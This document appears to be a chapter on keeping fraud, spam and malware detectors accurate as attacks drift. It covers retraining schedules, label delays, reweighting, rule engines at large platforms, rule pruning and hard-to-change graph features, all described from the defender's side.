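If a test breaks the second condition, for example because all the malware is older than the legitimate apps, a classifier can do well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for instead of whether it is malware. The third condition matters because precision depends on how common malware is. MaMaDroid scored up to 0.99 in its original tests, on data that was 86% malware. In the retest, it scored 0.97 on shuffled data with 90% malware, 0.83 on shuffled data with 10% malware, and 0.32 when the data with 10% malware was in chronological order. *TESSERACT*'s conditions have since become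 a standard. *DRMD* (2025), for example, follows them in testing a newer malware detector.

Time-ordered testing can also change which classifier looks best. A deep learning classifier averaged 0.64 over the two years, against DREBIN's 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. An operator who retrains often might therefore prefer DREBIN, while one who can't retrain would do better with deep learning.

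### What new labels recover

Pendlebury and colleagues then retrained DREBIN and MaMaDroid every month, after adding some or all of that month's apps with their correct labels. When they added only some, they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about, a technique called active learning. The table shows average F1 scores over the 24 test months.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
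|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling only about 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half the improvement it got from labelling every app. Labelling more than a quarter of the apps added almost no further improvement. Even with every app labelled, DREBIN scored about 9 points lower than it did on shuffled data, probably because some of each month's malware was unlike anything from earlier months.

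In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. On apps from 2012 to 2018, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of the malware on average. Labeling 200 apps a month, roughly 4% to 9% of that month's apps, and updating the classifier with them reduced the share missed to 14% with the best earlier method and 9% with their own.

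The method trains a neural network to place each app in an abstract space. Malware from the same family ends up very close together, malware from different families loosely together, and legitimate apps far from all of it. A modified version of known malware tends to fall near the rest of its family, so the classifier can recognise it without a new label. If an app's nearest neighbours have conflicting labels, the system sends it to an analyst. With 50 well-chosen labels a month, the method reached an average F1 score of 0.89, while the best earlier method needed 400.

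The method did less well on a second collection, from 2019 to 2021, so a decay rate from one period is a poor guide to another. With 200 labels a month, it missed 28% of the malware in that collection, while the best earlier method missed 40%. The experiments also used VirusTotal's settled verdicts, looked up afterwards, in place of analysts' labels. Real analysts would have had to decide within the month and would have made some mistakes.

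Better features can partly replace retraining. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used about 91,000 Windows programs, training on those seen up to September 2019 and testing on those from the next 12 months. The F1 score of a conventional classifier that examined each file without running it fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. Trident's F1 score was the same at the end of the year as at the start, without retraining.

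Trident also looks at what a program does when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing. A language model read the sandbox reports on malware from the training period and wrote detection rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that passed their checks, including a check that the rule flagged no legitimate program from that period. Trident then takes a majority vote among the conventional classifier, the rules, and the language model's own reading of the report.

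| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same, retrained monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident needs a sandbox report on every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. The language model was also trained years after these programs appeared, so its training data may have included some of them. To check whether this mattered, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. Recall was 93.9%, almost the same as the earlier rules achieved on the older data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the rules' accuracy. But because the new rules were written and tested on samples from the same year, the test provides little evidence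 about how their accuracy decays over time.

### Choosing an interval

If recall falls steadily by one percentage point a week and retraining restores it completely, the average loss is half of what builds up between retrainings. That is 2 points with retraining every four weeks, 0.5 with weekly retraining and about 0.07 with daily retraining. Moving from four-weekly to weekly retraining therefore reduces the average loss by 1.5 points, while moving from weekly to daily reduces it by only 0.4. A point a week is a plausible rate for Android malware, since the classifier that Chen and colleagues tested lost 23 points of F1 in 26 weeks.

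Late labels increase the loss, because a new classifier is then already out of date when it launches. With a delay of *L* weeks and a retraining interval of *T* weeks, the average loss is *L* + *T*/2 points. Payment companies may wait about 60 days, or 8.6 weeks, for disputes, so the average loss is 10.6 points with four-weekly retraining, 9.1 with weekly and 8.6 with daily. Halving the delay would reduce the average loss by 4.3 points, compared with about 2 points for switching from four-weekly to daily retraining.

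Retraining also costs money, mostly for computing, testing and staff time. If each retraining costs *C*, each point of lost recall costs *V* a week, and recall falls by *k* points a week, then retraining every *T* weeks has a total weekly cost of *C*/*T* + *VkT*/2. The cheapest interval is the square root of 2*C*/(*Vk*). For example, if retraining costs $20,000, a lost point costs $10,000 a week, and recall falls by one point a week, the best interval is two weeks. The best retraining frequency rises with the square root of the rate of decline, so if recall falls four times as fast, the best interval halves to one week.

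Real decay is less regular than this. The conventional classifier in the Trident experiment held up well for about eight months and then deteriorated sharply. An operator who measured it during the first six months might have concluded that it hardly needed retraining.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision to retrain as a forecast. According to Cash App's blog post on the same research, *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, the method uses past performance to predict the costs of keeping the old model and of replacing it. It recommends retraining when a cautious estimate of the cost is lower with a new model. The operator needs some past results and a rough idea of how expensive retraining is compared with mistakes.

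Another option is to retrain only when a monitor detects drift. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) considers this policy along with two others, never retraining and retraining on every new batch of data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared the three policies in 400 experiments. Retraining only on detected drift was much more accurate than never retraining and slightly less accurate than retraining on every batch. This policy uses less computing than retraining on every batch, but it depends on monitors that may detect only changes in the features.

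*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that production systems commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated approaches work better. It also notes that the old model keeps making decisions while its replacement is trained and launched. If training and launch take a week, they add a week to *L*.

### Payments: the age and source of labels

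Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested how much daily retraining helps when most labels arrive late. An industrial partner supplied data on more than 75 million online payments made by European cardholders from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent.

Investigators' reports on the riskiest cards arrive right away, while labels for the other payments come later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators check 100 cards a day and that the remaining labels arrive after 15 days. They replayed the payments in order, retrained most of the classifiers every day, and counted how many of each day's 100 cards had been used for fraud.

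| Classifier | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once and never updated | 20 | 23 |
| Retrained daily on late labels | 24 | 24 |
| Retrained daily on late labels and investigators' reports, pooled | 25 | 25 |
| Retrained daily on correct labels for all recent payments | 27 | 31 |
| Retrained daily on investigators' reports only | 35 | 36 |
| Separate classifiers for reports and late labels, averaged | 38 | 38 |

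In the 2014–15 data, retraining daily on late labels found only one more fraudulent card per 100 investigated than not retraining. Adding the investigators' reports to the same pool hardly helped, probably because the late labels far outnumbered them. The data averaged about 185,000 payments a day, and only a tiny fraction came from the 100 cards under investigation. Training one classifier on the reports and another on the late labels, then averaging their probabilities, raised the number of fraudulent cards found to 38 per 100.

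Newer data explains only part of the improvement. The classifier trained on correct labels for every recent payment, which no bank could have in practice, found fewer fraudulent cards than the one trained only on investigators' reports. Investigators see mostly payments that look fraudulent, so a classifier trained on their reports learns to tell real fraud from honest payments that resemble it, which is what matters when choosing the top 100 cards. The classifier trained on reports was the worst at ranking all payments by risk, so it would be a poor choice for a bank that wanted to score every payment accurately.

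The experiment also isolates the effect of delay. In a version with a seven-day wait, a classifier trained on about a week of fully labelled recent payments found 30 fraudulent cards per 100 in 2014–15, while one trained on a similar amount of data from a week earlier found 25.

Weighting, which corrects the data from a holdout, worsened the classifier trained on investigators' reports. In 2014–15, the classifier found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 with weights and 32 without. Investigators deliberately choose the most fraud-like examples, and the formula gives the least weight to the examples most likely to be chosen.

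All these results come from replayed data, and the daily numbers varied widely because the amount of fraud varied. To test a sudden change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from two non-consecutive months, and repeated this ten times. After the break, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the classifier trained on late labels and by 7.7% for the averaged pair.

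Payment companies retrain often but publish little about what they gain from it. Stripe trains and evaluates new fraud models daily, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, and described daily retraining on its own website in 2021. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that removing one component of the model in 2022 cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers can now run several experiments in a working day. It gives no figure for how much fraud faster retraining prevents.

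The closest thing to a measured gain comes from Coinbase, where Tan and colleagues retrained the classifier monthly. Retraining improved detection of the coordinated attack by 9 percentage points.

### Adjusting the weights of existing indicators

Amazon has a faster method that leaves its classifiers unchanged and adjusts how much each one counts. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe the system, which works on top of several modules that each score an order for risk. FraudFox multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of fraud, *y*. When the true outcome *z* becomes known (1 for fraud, 0 for an honest order), it updates the weights:

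new weights = old weights + *a* × *K* × (*z* − *y*)

The last term is the error. If FraudFox gave an order a 20% chance of fraud and the order was fraudulent, the error is 0.8, and the modules that scored it as risky gain weight. If the order was legitimate, the error is −0.2, and those modules lose a little weight. *K*, the Kalman gain, determines how far each weight moves, with more uncertain weights moving further. It comes from the Kalman filter, a 1960 method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

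In an ordinary Kalman filter, each new label reduces the uncertainty about the weights, so they gradually settle. This is a problem when fraudsters keep changing their methods. The factor *a* can keep the weights from settling, because the uncertainty changes in proportion to *a*(*a* − 2) after each label. When *a* is 1, the filter behaves normally. When *a* is 2, the uncertainty stays the same. Above 2, it grows, so new labels count for more and old ones for less.

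FraudFox also learns more from orders near the limit. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters probe the system for gaps and then tend to place orders just inside the limit. An order at distance *D* from the limit therefore gets a weight of β*e*^(−α*D*), where β is the weight at the limit and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The limit depends on the order's value *v*. FraudFox passes an order when the expected profit from passing it is higher than from investigating it, which is true when the probability of fraud is below

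(*c* + *f* + *vm*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

Here *c* is the cost of an investigation, *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer, *m* the profit margin, and *d* the share of the order's value lost to a missed fraud. With the invented values *c* = $5, *f* = $20, *m* = 10% and *d* = 90%, FraudFox would pass a $50 order if its chance of fraud was at most about 43%, but a $500 order only if the chance was at most about 14%.

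Amazon uses FraudFox, and Butler and colleagues publish a smoothed chart in which losses from missed fraud are lower with it than without it. They call this a "visible reduction" but give no amount or percentage.

The FraudFox paper also describes an artificial test in which two modules, one almost perfect and one almost useless, swapped roles partway through. With fixed weights, the errors stayed high. Both versions of FraudFox recovered, and the one that forgot old data recovered faster. The test favours reweighting because the module that became accurate was there from the start. Reweighting cannot catch a new kind of fraud that none of the modules recognises, so somebody still has to retrain them or write a new rule.

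### How frequent retraining can do harm

A classifier trained only on recent data may stop detecting older attacks. Suppose a company trains on the last 12 months of payments, and a fraud scheme that its defences stopped 14 months ago comes back. The training data contain no examples of the scheme, so the classifier may miss it.

However, keeping every old file takes a lot of resources. Chen and colleagues note that an antivirus company could receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day. One compromise is to keep a small, well-chosen sample of old files and include it in every training run. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one such method, MADAR, which keeps a mixture of typical and unusual files.

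Frequent retraining also spreads bad labels faster. If spammers vote "not spam" on their own messages, a filter retrained nightly can learn from those votes by morning, while a monthly schedule leaves time to remove them. The risk is greater when a classifier learns from its own predictions. Chen and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that avoided the cost of human labels by treating its own verdicts as correct. Later researchers found that it quickly poisoned itself, because each mistake became training data for the next version.

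*Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018), an article by the fraud-detection company Sift, explains that the company has to retrain its models often, even though they also adjust in real time, and that each new release can cause problems. Sift gives each online event a risk score from 0 to 100 for thousands of businesses. If a business blocks everything above 80 and a new model gives honest customers slightly higher scores, the business will start turning some of them away, even if the new model ranks risks better than the old one.

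*ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a bank's model for detecting fraudulent business deposits made after hours, proposes that monitors should only raise alerts and that people should approve each retraining. The monitors would raise an alert if, for example, a 30-day average of the model's accuracy measure fell more than 5% below its baseline. The bank had not yet deployed any of this.

### Natural drift and drift caused by attackers

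Retraining treats all drift alike, but drift caused by attackers may speed up in response to the defence. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of network attacks, notes that attackers change their tactics because security teams are tracking them. Attackers may also change for other reasons, such as having a new product to sell or a new version of Android to work with.

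The type of error gives a first clue to what has changed, since a classifier should raise more false alarms when legitimate behaviour changes and miss more attacks when malicious behaviour changes. Over its two test years, DREBIN without retraining wrongly flagged 965 legitimate apps and missed 3,851 malicious ones. In the Trident experiment, the conventional classifier's decline came entirely from missed malware.

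Saul and colleagues also separated malware families that were in the training data from families that were not. The conventional classifier missed 3.6% of the malware from known families in October 2019 and 15.3% in September 2020. That September, it missed 27% of the malware from new families, but those families made up only 15% of all malware. Known families accounted for about three quarters of the misses, so most of the decline came from changes to existing malware.

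None of this proves that malware developers were trying to evade detection. Those who wrote the malware in these collections had never encountered DREBIN or the classifier in the Trident experiment. Malware developers test their files on public scanners such as VirusTotal, as Saul and colleagues note, but those scanners run commercial products. Research classifiers may therefore decay more slowly than a deployed classifier that attackers can test directly.

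The payment studies are no clearer on this point. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show that card payments drift, but their results don't separate changes in customers' behavior from changes in fraudsters' behavior. The timing of the coordinated attack at Coinbase may have had nothing to do with the classifier. Butler and colleagues assume that fraudsters gather just below FraudFox's limit and illustrate this with a diagram, without data.

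Laboratory experiments can separate the two kinds of drift by creating one of them. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over three years of data, on both ordinary new malware and malware that a program had disguised. Keeping a detector up to date and making it resistant to disguise were largely separate problems. No earlier method improved both, but retraining on a mixture of new and disguised malware did.

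To help determine whether attackers are causing a new classifier's performance to decline, an operator could run it for a month without letting it block anything. Attackers cannot react to a classifier that has not yet acted, so any decline in that month has other causes. If performance declines faster once blocking starts, attackers are the likely reason. This comparison requires a holdout of payments that the classifier would otherwise block, to supply labels.

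## Written rules and fast release

Engineers can't retrain a model until they have labels, and then they have to test and launch it. A written rule avoids most of that wait. An analyst who finds a few hundred messages linking to the same fake gift card offer can write a rule that catches the rest that afternoon, without training data. Facebook wrote in 2013 that spam on its site changed from day to day or even from hour to hour. Scammers might offer a free iPad one day and gift certificates the next.

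### What rules add to a model

Companies with good models also keep writing rules because some decisions aren't predictions. "Policy rules above machine learning" was among the design principles on Stein's slides in 2011, partly for this reason. Stein and colleagues mention Facebook pages whose owners want stricter spam filtering, and behaviour that people find creepier in one region than in another. They argue that building such preferences into a learned model would only damage its performance. A rule can instead apply a more aggressive classifier to the pages whose owners asked for it.

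A rule can also limit where a model acts. Stein and colleagues report that putting a condition in front of a classifier can raise its precision significantly with little loss of recall, though they give no figures. A classifier trained on noisy labels might be poor in general but excellent on one narrow slice of traffic. The earlier example of 10 million payments shows how large the effect could be. The classifier flagged 8,000 frauds and 49,950 honest payments, a precision of 14%. Suppose first-time customers make 95% of the fraudulent payments and 10% of the honest ones, and a rule lets the classifier block only their payments. If its errors are spread evenly, it now flags 7,600 frauds and 4,995 honest payments. Precision rises to 60%, while recall falls only from 80% to 76%.

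Investigators' discoveries often become rules as well. According to Facebook's summary of talks at a 2019 conference, Tim Larson and Kevin Qi of Microsoft described a fraud in which criminals generate fake calls and texts to foreign phone numbers and take a share of the charges. Microsoft wrote a detector by hand based on its investigators' findings and also built a machine-learned reputation system for phone numbers.

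### Click fraud at Microsoft

Advertisers on a search engine usually pay for each click, and other websites that show the ads receive a share of the money. A dishonest website owner can therefore earn money by sending bots to click the ads on their own site. *Click Fraud Detection* (2014) describes five years of filtering such clicks at adCenter, Microsoft's advertising system.

The system had to check about 1 billion events an hour, or nearly 280,000 a second. At that volume, a rule that wrongly flags one event in 10,000 makes 100,000 mistakes an hour.

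Counting clicks per machine is not enough to find fraud, because some botnets click fewer than 20 times a day from each machine, which is hard to tell from a person shopping. In *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*, Daswani and Stoppelman describe a botnet of more than 100,000 machines that attempted such a "low-noise" attack on search engines. If 100,000 machines each click 19 times a day, they produce 1.9 million clicks, and a rule that flags machines with 20 or more clicks a day catches none of them. Google looked for what the machines had in common and marked as invalid every click on its ads that fit the botnet's pattern.

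Microsoft's system at first discarded traffic it classified as bad, but later kept every record and marked the bad ones. Discarding saves storage, but it leaves engineers with no old fraud to test new rules on. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the company also cannot work out which publishers it underpaid.

Microsoft also gave a single module the final decision on whether an advertiser pays for a click. Many filters can examine the click and flag it, but they can't drop it. If they could, engineers would have to search through all of them to find out why a click was missing from a bill. The system records which rule was responsible for each decision, so engineers can look this up. When a rule misfires, they can also find and reverse all of its decisions.

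Rules that count clicks "per user" need a definition of a user, and every definition has a weakness. A website can recognise a returning browser by its cookie, a small file that the site stores there, but a bot that deletes its cookies looks like a new user at every click. An IP address is harder to change, but a whole office may share one. Microsoft therefore used several redundant definitions at once, so a bot that evaded the limit under one could still exceed it under another.

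### When one rule hides another

Recording only the first rule that matched a click can mislead whoever later decides which rules to keep. For each event, Microsoft recorded a rule bitmap, a row of bits in which each bit is 1 if its rule matched and 0 if it didn't. With 64 rules, a bitmap takes only 8 bytes, or about 8 gigabytes an hour at Microsoft's volume.

Suppose rule A flags any IP address with more than 50 clicks a day, and rule B flags clicks on ads that the system never displayed. Together they catch 1,000 clicks.

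| Rule A | Rule B | Bitmap | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Matched | 11 | 880 |
| Matched | No match | 10 | 100 |
| No match | Matched | 01 | 20 |

If the system checked rule A first and stopped at the first match, its log would attribute 980 clicks to A and 20 to B. An analyst looking for rules to delete would probably choose B. The bitmaps show that B matched 900 clicks, 880 of which A also matched. If the attacker later spreads the clicks over a botnet, so that no address exceeds 50 a day, A will catch nothing. B, if it is still in place, will catch 900 of the 1,000.

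The bitmaps also show which clicks only one rule catches. Deleting only A would lose 100 clicks and deleting only B would lose 20, but deleting both would lose all 1,000, because both rules catch the other 880.

### Testing a change before release

Before releasing a new model, Microsoft ran it silently alongside the current one, as Bursztein recommends, and compared their decisions. Two good models agree on nearly everything, so investigators can focus on the clicks where they differ. If the models agree on 99.9% of events, they still disagree on a million an hour, and investigators can estimate which model is right more often from a random sample of a few hundred. Attackers have not yet reacted to the new model, so the comparison cannot show how long the model will stay effective.

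Microsoft also replayed confirmed fraud cases through new versions before release, so engineers could find out if a new version missed a botnet that the old one caught. This protects against the forgetting described in the previous section. The replay requires the system to keep its records, and it covers only known fraud.

### What Microsoft's filter achieved

*Click Fraud Detection* reports that 82.6% of clicks were billable, so Microsoft did not charge for about one click in six. This share is not a measure of fraud, because unbilled clicks on an advertising network typically include accidental double clicks and clicks from harmless bots such as search engine crawlers.

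The traffic that the system filtered out was 5 to 50 times worse in quality than the traffic it kept. This is good evidence that most of the filtered clicks were rightly removed, since a filter that removed clicks at random would leave the two groups alike. But it is very weak evidence of how much fraud remained. Suppose that 5% of honest clicks and 0.5% of filtered clicks lead to a purchase, a tenfold difference. If a tenth of the kept clicks were undetected fraud that never led to a purchase, the purchase rate of the kept clicks would be 4.5%, still nine times that of the filtered clicks.

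The quality of the kept traffic stayed within a few percent over six months, which is more informative. In the same example, undetected fraud that grew from a tenth to a fifth of the kept clicks would cut their purchase rate from 4.5% to 4%, a fall of 11%. An increase of that size would probably have been visible, but a steady amount of undetected fraud would not, because it would lower the quality of every month equally.

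After one update, the system began filtering 100% of the clicks from each of four publishers. This sudden jump fits publishers whose traffic was entirely fake, since a real website would have had at least a few genuine visitors. But a faulty rule that matched some harmless feature of the four sites would cause the same jump, and only investigating the sites could show which explanation is right.

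A high rate of invalid clicks from a source was Microsoft's most useful warning sign, accounting for 61% of the fraud revenue it detected. Existing filters help determine that rate, so the sign works best against fraudsters they have already partly caught. A publisher whose fake clicks trigger no rule has a low invalid-click rate and appears legitimate.

None of these figures includes undetected fraud, so Microsoft's recall is unknown. The figures also come from Microsoft, which advertisers were paying for the service.

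### Rule engines at Twitter and Facebook

At some companies, a rule took longer to release than to write. According to Stein and colleagues, features in Facebook's early system were part of the program's source code. When an attack called for a new feature, engineers had to write it, review it, test it and send the new code to thousands of machines. A rule engine avoids this by treating rules as data that a running program can load.

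Twitter announced its engine, BotMaker, in August 2014. Spammers could learn almost everything about how Twitter worked from the interfaces that it offered to outside developers, and any check that delayed tweets would annoy users. As SiliconANGLE's *Twitter's Big Data crunching 'BotMaker' muscles in on spam* (2014) describes it, BotMaker divided the work by speed:

- Scarecrow checked tweets, retweets and messages as users sent them, and had to be fast. BotMaker could accept an action, deny it or challenge the user.
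- Sniper ran slower machine-learned models on users and content soon afterwards. By then a message might be public, so the responses included deleting it, resetting a password and suspending the account.
- Periodic jobs searched for patterns in behaviour over longer periods.

BotMaker let Twitter respond to a new attack in minutes, rather than the hours or days it had taken to change, test and release code. Twitter said key spam metrics had fallen by 40% since the launch, as SecurityWeek reported in *'BotMaker' Helps Twitter Reduce Spam by 40 Percent*. Neither account specifies the metrics or the period. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much of the fall came from releasing rules faster, from the new models in Sniper, or from spammers losing interest.

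Facebook's engine, Sigma, evaluated a set of policies for every interaction, from a status update to a "like". Engineers first wrote these policies in FXL, a language Facebook had designed for the purpose. FXL let them release features without restarting anything, but it was slow. They therefore wrote the speed-critical parts in another language inside Sigma, and those parts took longer to release.

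*Fighting spam with Haskell* (Marlow, 2015) describes the two-year project in which Facebook replaced FXL with Haskell, an established programming language. Haskell's compiler rejects many faulty policies before they run, and policies written in it cannot accidentally interfere with one another. Whenever an engineer checks in a change, Sigma loads it on every machine within minutes. Requests are short, so those in progress finish on the old code while new ones start on the new code. If a policy uses too much memory, Sigma stops that request and continues with the others. By 2015 the system handled more than a million requests a second. Marlow reports that it contained hundreds of thousands of lines of Haskell and that the spam-fighting team had dozens of engineers.

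Reports on more recent engines describe similar benefits. At the delivery company DoorDash, rules were part of the application code, and even small changes took days. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) describes the engine that replaced this arrangement. The social network Bluesky adopted Osprey, an engine that the chat service Discord built and then released as open source. Bluesky's analysts used to ask an engineer to write a rule when they spotted an attack, but now they write their own. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* gives an example of about 20 lines that labels new accounts as spammers if they come from high-risk countries and use a domain known for T-shirt spam.

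| Engine | Releasing a rule | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| BotMaker, Twitter | Hours or days before, minutes after | Key spam metrics down 40% |
| Sigma in Haskell, Facebook | Minutes | 20% to 30% more traffic on the same hardware |
| DoorDash | Hours or days before, minutes after | Rollout time down by over 80%, and fraud costs down by an unstated amount |
| Osprey, Bluesky | Through an engineer before, by analysts after | 22 new rules a month instead of 13 |

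Only Twitter reports a figure for abuse. Facebook's figure concerns computing costs, and Bluesky's is a count of rules, which doesn't show whether the rules were good. The argument for fast release therefore rests mostly on the logic of the adversarial cycle, in which attackers benefit from every hour before a response takes effect. Facebook's decision to spend two years rebuilding an engine that already worked is also some evidence, since the company could see its own abuse data.

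Fast release also makes mistakes more harmful. DoorDash's engine handles about 10,000 requests a second at peak, so a careless rule that blocked 1% of them would turn away 60,000 requests in ten minutes. Jiang and Upadhyaya describe several checks before a rule goes live. The engine can replay the rule against recorded requests, then run it in "shadow mode", which evaluates it on live traffic without affecting anyone. Teams can then try variants on separate groups of users. A few minutes in shadow mode will show whether a rule matches far too many people, but not whether those people are fraudsters, because the chargebacks that would confirm fraud take weeks to arrive.

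These engines let companies combine rules with models, because a rule can call a model. Discord's rules, for example, can use a model's estimate of the probability that a link is spam. Osprey's rules can also call language models that a company has trained for the task, according to the documentation of the AT Protocol, which Bluesky runs on.

### Stale and surplus rules

When rules are easy to write, teams write many of them. Miller and Ayu report in *Osprey* that Discord had 2,288 rules in December 2025, and that an average action triggered about 500 of them. If Bluesky kept adding 22 rules a month and removed none, it would have 264 more after a year.

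Rules, like models, become outdated when fraudsters change tactics. A rule that sends suspicious payments to a human reviewer may be accurate when an analyst writes it but later flag only honest customers until somebody notices. Retraining replaces a whole model at once, but a company has to review its rules one by one. Each rule also takes computing power to run, especially if it needs a calculation such as the customer's average spending over the past month.

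In *ARMS* (2020), Aparício, Barata and colleagues at Feedzai, which provides fraud detection to two online merchants, studied how many rules those merchants could do without. Each rule accepts a payment, declines it or sends it to a reviewer, and when several rules match, the one with the highest priority decides. Some rules also put a card or email address on a blacklist that other rules check, so switching off a rule that adds to the blacklist can silently disable the rules that rely on it. Judging each rule by its own accuracy would miss these interactions.

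Their program therefore evaluated whole sets of rules. It started with random selections of rules, replayed past payments through each, kept the best few, combined and randomly altered them, and repeated the process many times. It searched for the set that performed best on one month of data, and the researchers tested the result on a later month.

At the first merchant, the program switched off about half of the 193 rules while keeping at least 95% of the original recall. At the second, it switched off about 80% without raising the false positive rate. The second merchant's collection had grown from 77 rules to 90 in seven months. Trying thousands of random selections of rules there and keeping the best worked about as well as the more elaborate search, which suggests that much of the collection was redundant. But when the researchers switched off every optional rule at the first merchant,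 the system missed too much fraud to meet their minimum for recall.

The result probably overstates how many rules a merchant can safely delete. Aparício and colleagues replayed past payments and did not try the smaller sets in production, so the fraudsters in their data faced the full set of rules. In the earlier example, rule B was nearly redundant until the attacker learned to avoid rule A. An operator could reduce this risk by moving surplus rules into shadow mode instead of deleting them, although the rules would still use computing power.

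The program also left the first merchant's decline rules alone. That merchant had about 14 times as many automatically declined payments as confirmed frauds, and almost nobody had checked whether the declines were right. Finding out which of these rules still catch any fraud would require a holdout.

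## Features that are costly for attackers to change

Many of the rules in the previous section test something an attacker can change in minutes, such as the wording of a message or the number of clicks from one IP address. These rules stop working once fraudsters figure them out, so defenders also look for features that attackers can change only by spending money or time or by losing income.

### When an attack stops paying

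Suppose a spammer earns *r* dollars a day from each fake account, a new account costs *c* dollars, and accounts survive for *T* days on average before the site removes them. The spam is profitable as long as

*r* × *T* > *c*

A hypothetical account that costs a spammer $1 (*c*) and earns 30 cents a day (*r*) has to survive for more than 3.3 days to make a profit. If the site removes a constant share of the spammer's remaining accounts each day, the average number of days an account survives is 1 divided by that share. The spammer therefore loses money once the site removes more than *r*/*c* of the remaining accounts a day, which is 30% in this example.

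Suppose the site's classifier then starts using account age as a feature and removes new accounts after two days. A $1 account now earns 60 cents, so the spammer loses 40 cents on each. The spammer could switch to year-old accounts at $3 each. If those last 15 days, each one earns $4.50 and the spam is profitable again. Using age would stop this spammer only if old accounts cost more than $4.50 or the site caught them within ten days.

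It also matters whether the attacker has to spend money or effort once or for every account. Software that rewords each message might cost $5,000, but that is only 5 cents per account over 100,000 accounts. If every account needs 50 real friends, the spammer has to win over 50 people for each of the 100,000 accounts. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, call a feature low-cost if an attacker can change it without much time, effort or money, and high-cost otherwise. For example, they describe a Twitter account's follower count as expensive to change, since an attacker has to pay more for a fake account that already has many followers.

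The condition does not apply to attackers with aims other than money. A group that spreads propaganda may accept a loss on every account.

### Judging an account by its neighbours

Facebook used hard-to-change features to find abusive accounts, both fake and hijacked, that its other defences had missed. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), most of whom helped to build the system as Facebook staff, describe it in *Deep Entity Classification*. By then it had run for more than two years and led to the removal of hundreds of millions of accounts.

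Xu and colleagues distinguish direct features from deep ones. Direct features describe the account itself, such as its age or the number of friend requests it has sent, and the account's owner controls most of them. Deep features describe the things connected to the account, including friends, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses. One example is the average age of its friends' accounts. An attacker can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

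The system computes deep features automatically. It follows an account's links to its neighbours, and usually to their neighbours, then summarises each direct feature across all these neighbours with statistics such as the maximum, the mean, and the 25th and 75th percentiles. For a categorical feature such as home country, it calculates the number of different values and how common the most frequent one is. This produces more than 20,000 features for each account.

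Some of these statistics are much harder to manipulate than others. If a fake account has 50 friends, all week-old fake accounts, adding one friend with a ten-year-old account raises the maximum age to ten years. Raising the 75th percentile to ten years takes 17 such friends, and raising the 25th percentile takes 151. Real people also have to accept the requests. Many will refuse, and Facebook's other systems can catch a large number of refusals as a warning sign.

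Deep features can also reveal accounts created in bulk. If a script registers hundreds of accounts from one IP address, each account has hundreds of suspiciously similar neighbours.

Xu and colleagues left direct features out of the classifier. In an earlier spam-detection experiment, they had included whether a user posts web links. Spammers post links much more often, so this feature dominated the model, which then classified almost everyone who posted a link as abusive. A spammer who discovered the feature could also have evaded it by putting the link inside a picture. Leaving out age, gender and country also avoided the risk that the classifier would learn to associate young age with abuse, since attackers often give their fake accounts a young age.

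### Two stages of training

A classifier with 20,000 features needs many examples, but Facebook's expert reviewers had labelled only 240,000 accounts for training, half of them abusive. Facebook had far more labels of lower quality, including about 30 million for fake accounts alone. These came from user reports, the signatures of known attack waves and, in more than half of cases, simple rules, such as one against sending friend requests too quickly. Experts checked a random sample of these lower-quality labels and found that 90% to 95% were correct.

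In the first stage, the engineers trained a neural network on the easily obtained labels to recognise four kinds of abusive account: fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming. They then kept only the 32 numbers that the network computes in the layer just before its predictions. These numbers summarise the 20,000 features in a form useful for recognising all four kinds.

In the second stage, they trained a small set of decision trees on the 32 numbers, using the expert labels. With so few inputs, 240,000 examples are plenty. The second stage also makes the classifier less likely to repeat the mistakes of older defences. Most of the first-stage labels came from those defences, whereas the experts labelled a random sample of users. The correction is only partial, since the trees can't use information that the network left out of the 32 numbers.

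Xu and colleagues tested three classifiers on 60,000 other accounts that had got past the site's early defences. Half of them were abusive.

| Classifier | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|
| Direct features, expert labels | Never reached 95% precision |
| Deep features, cheap labels only | 22% |
| Deep features, both stages | 50% |

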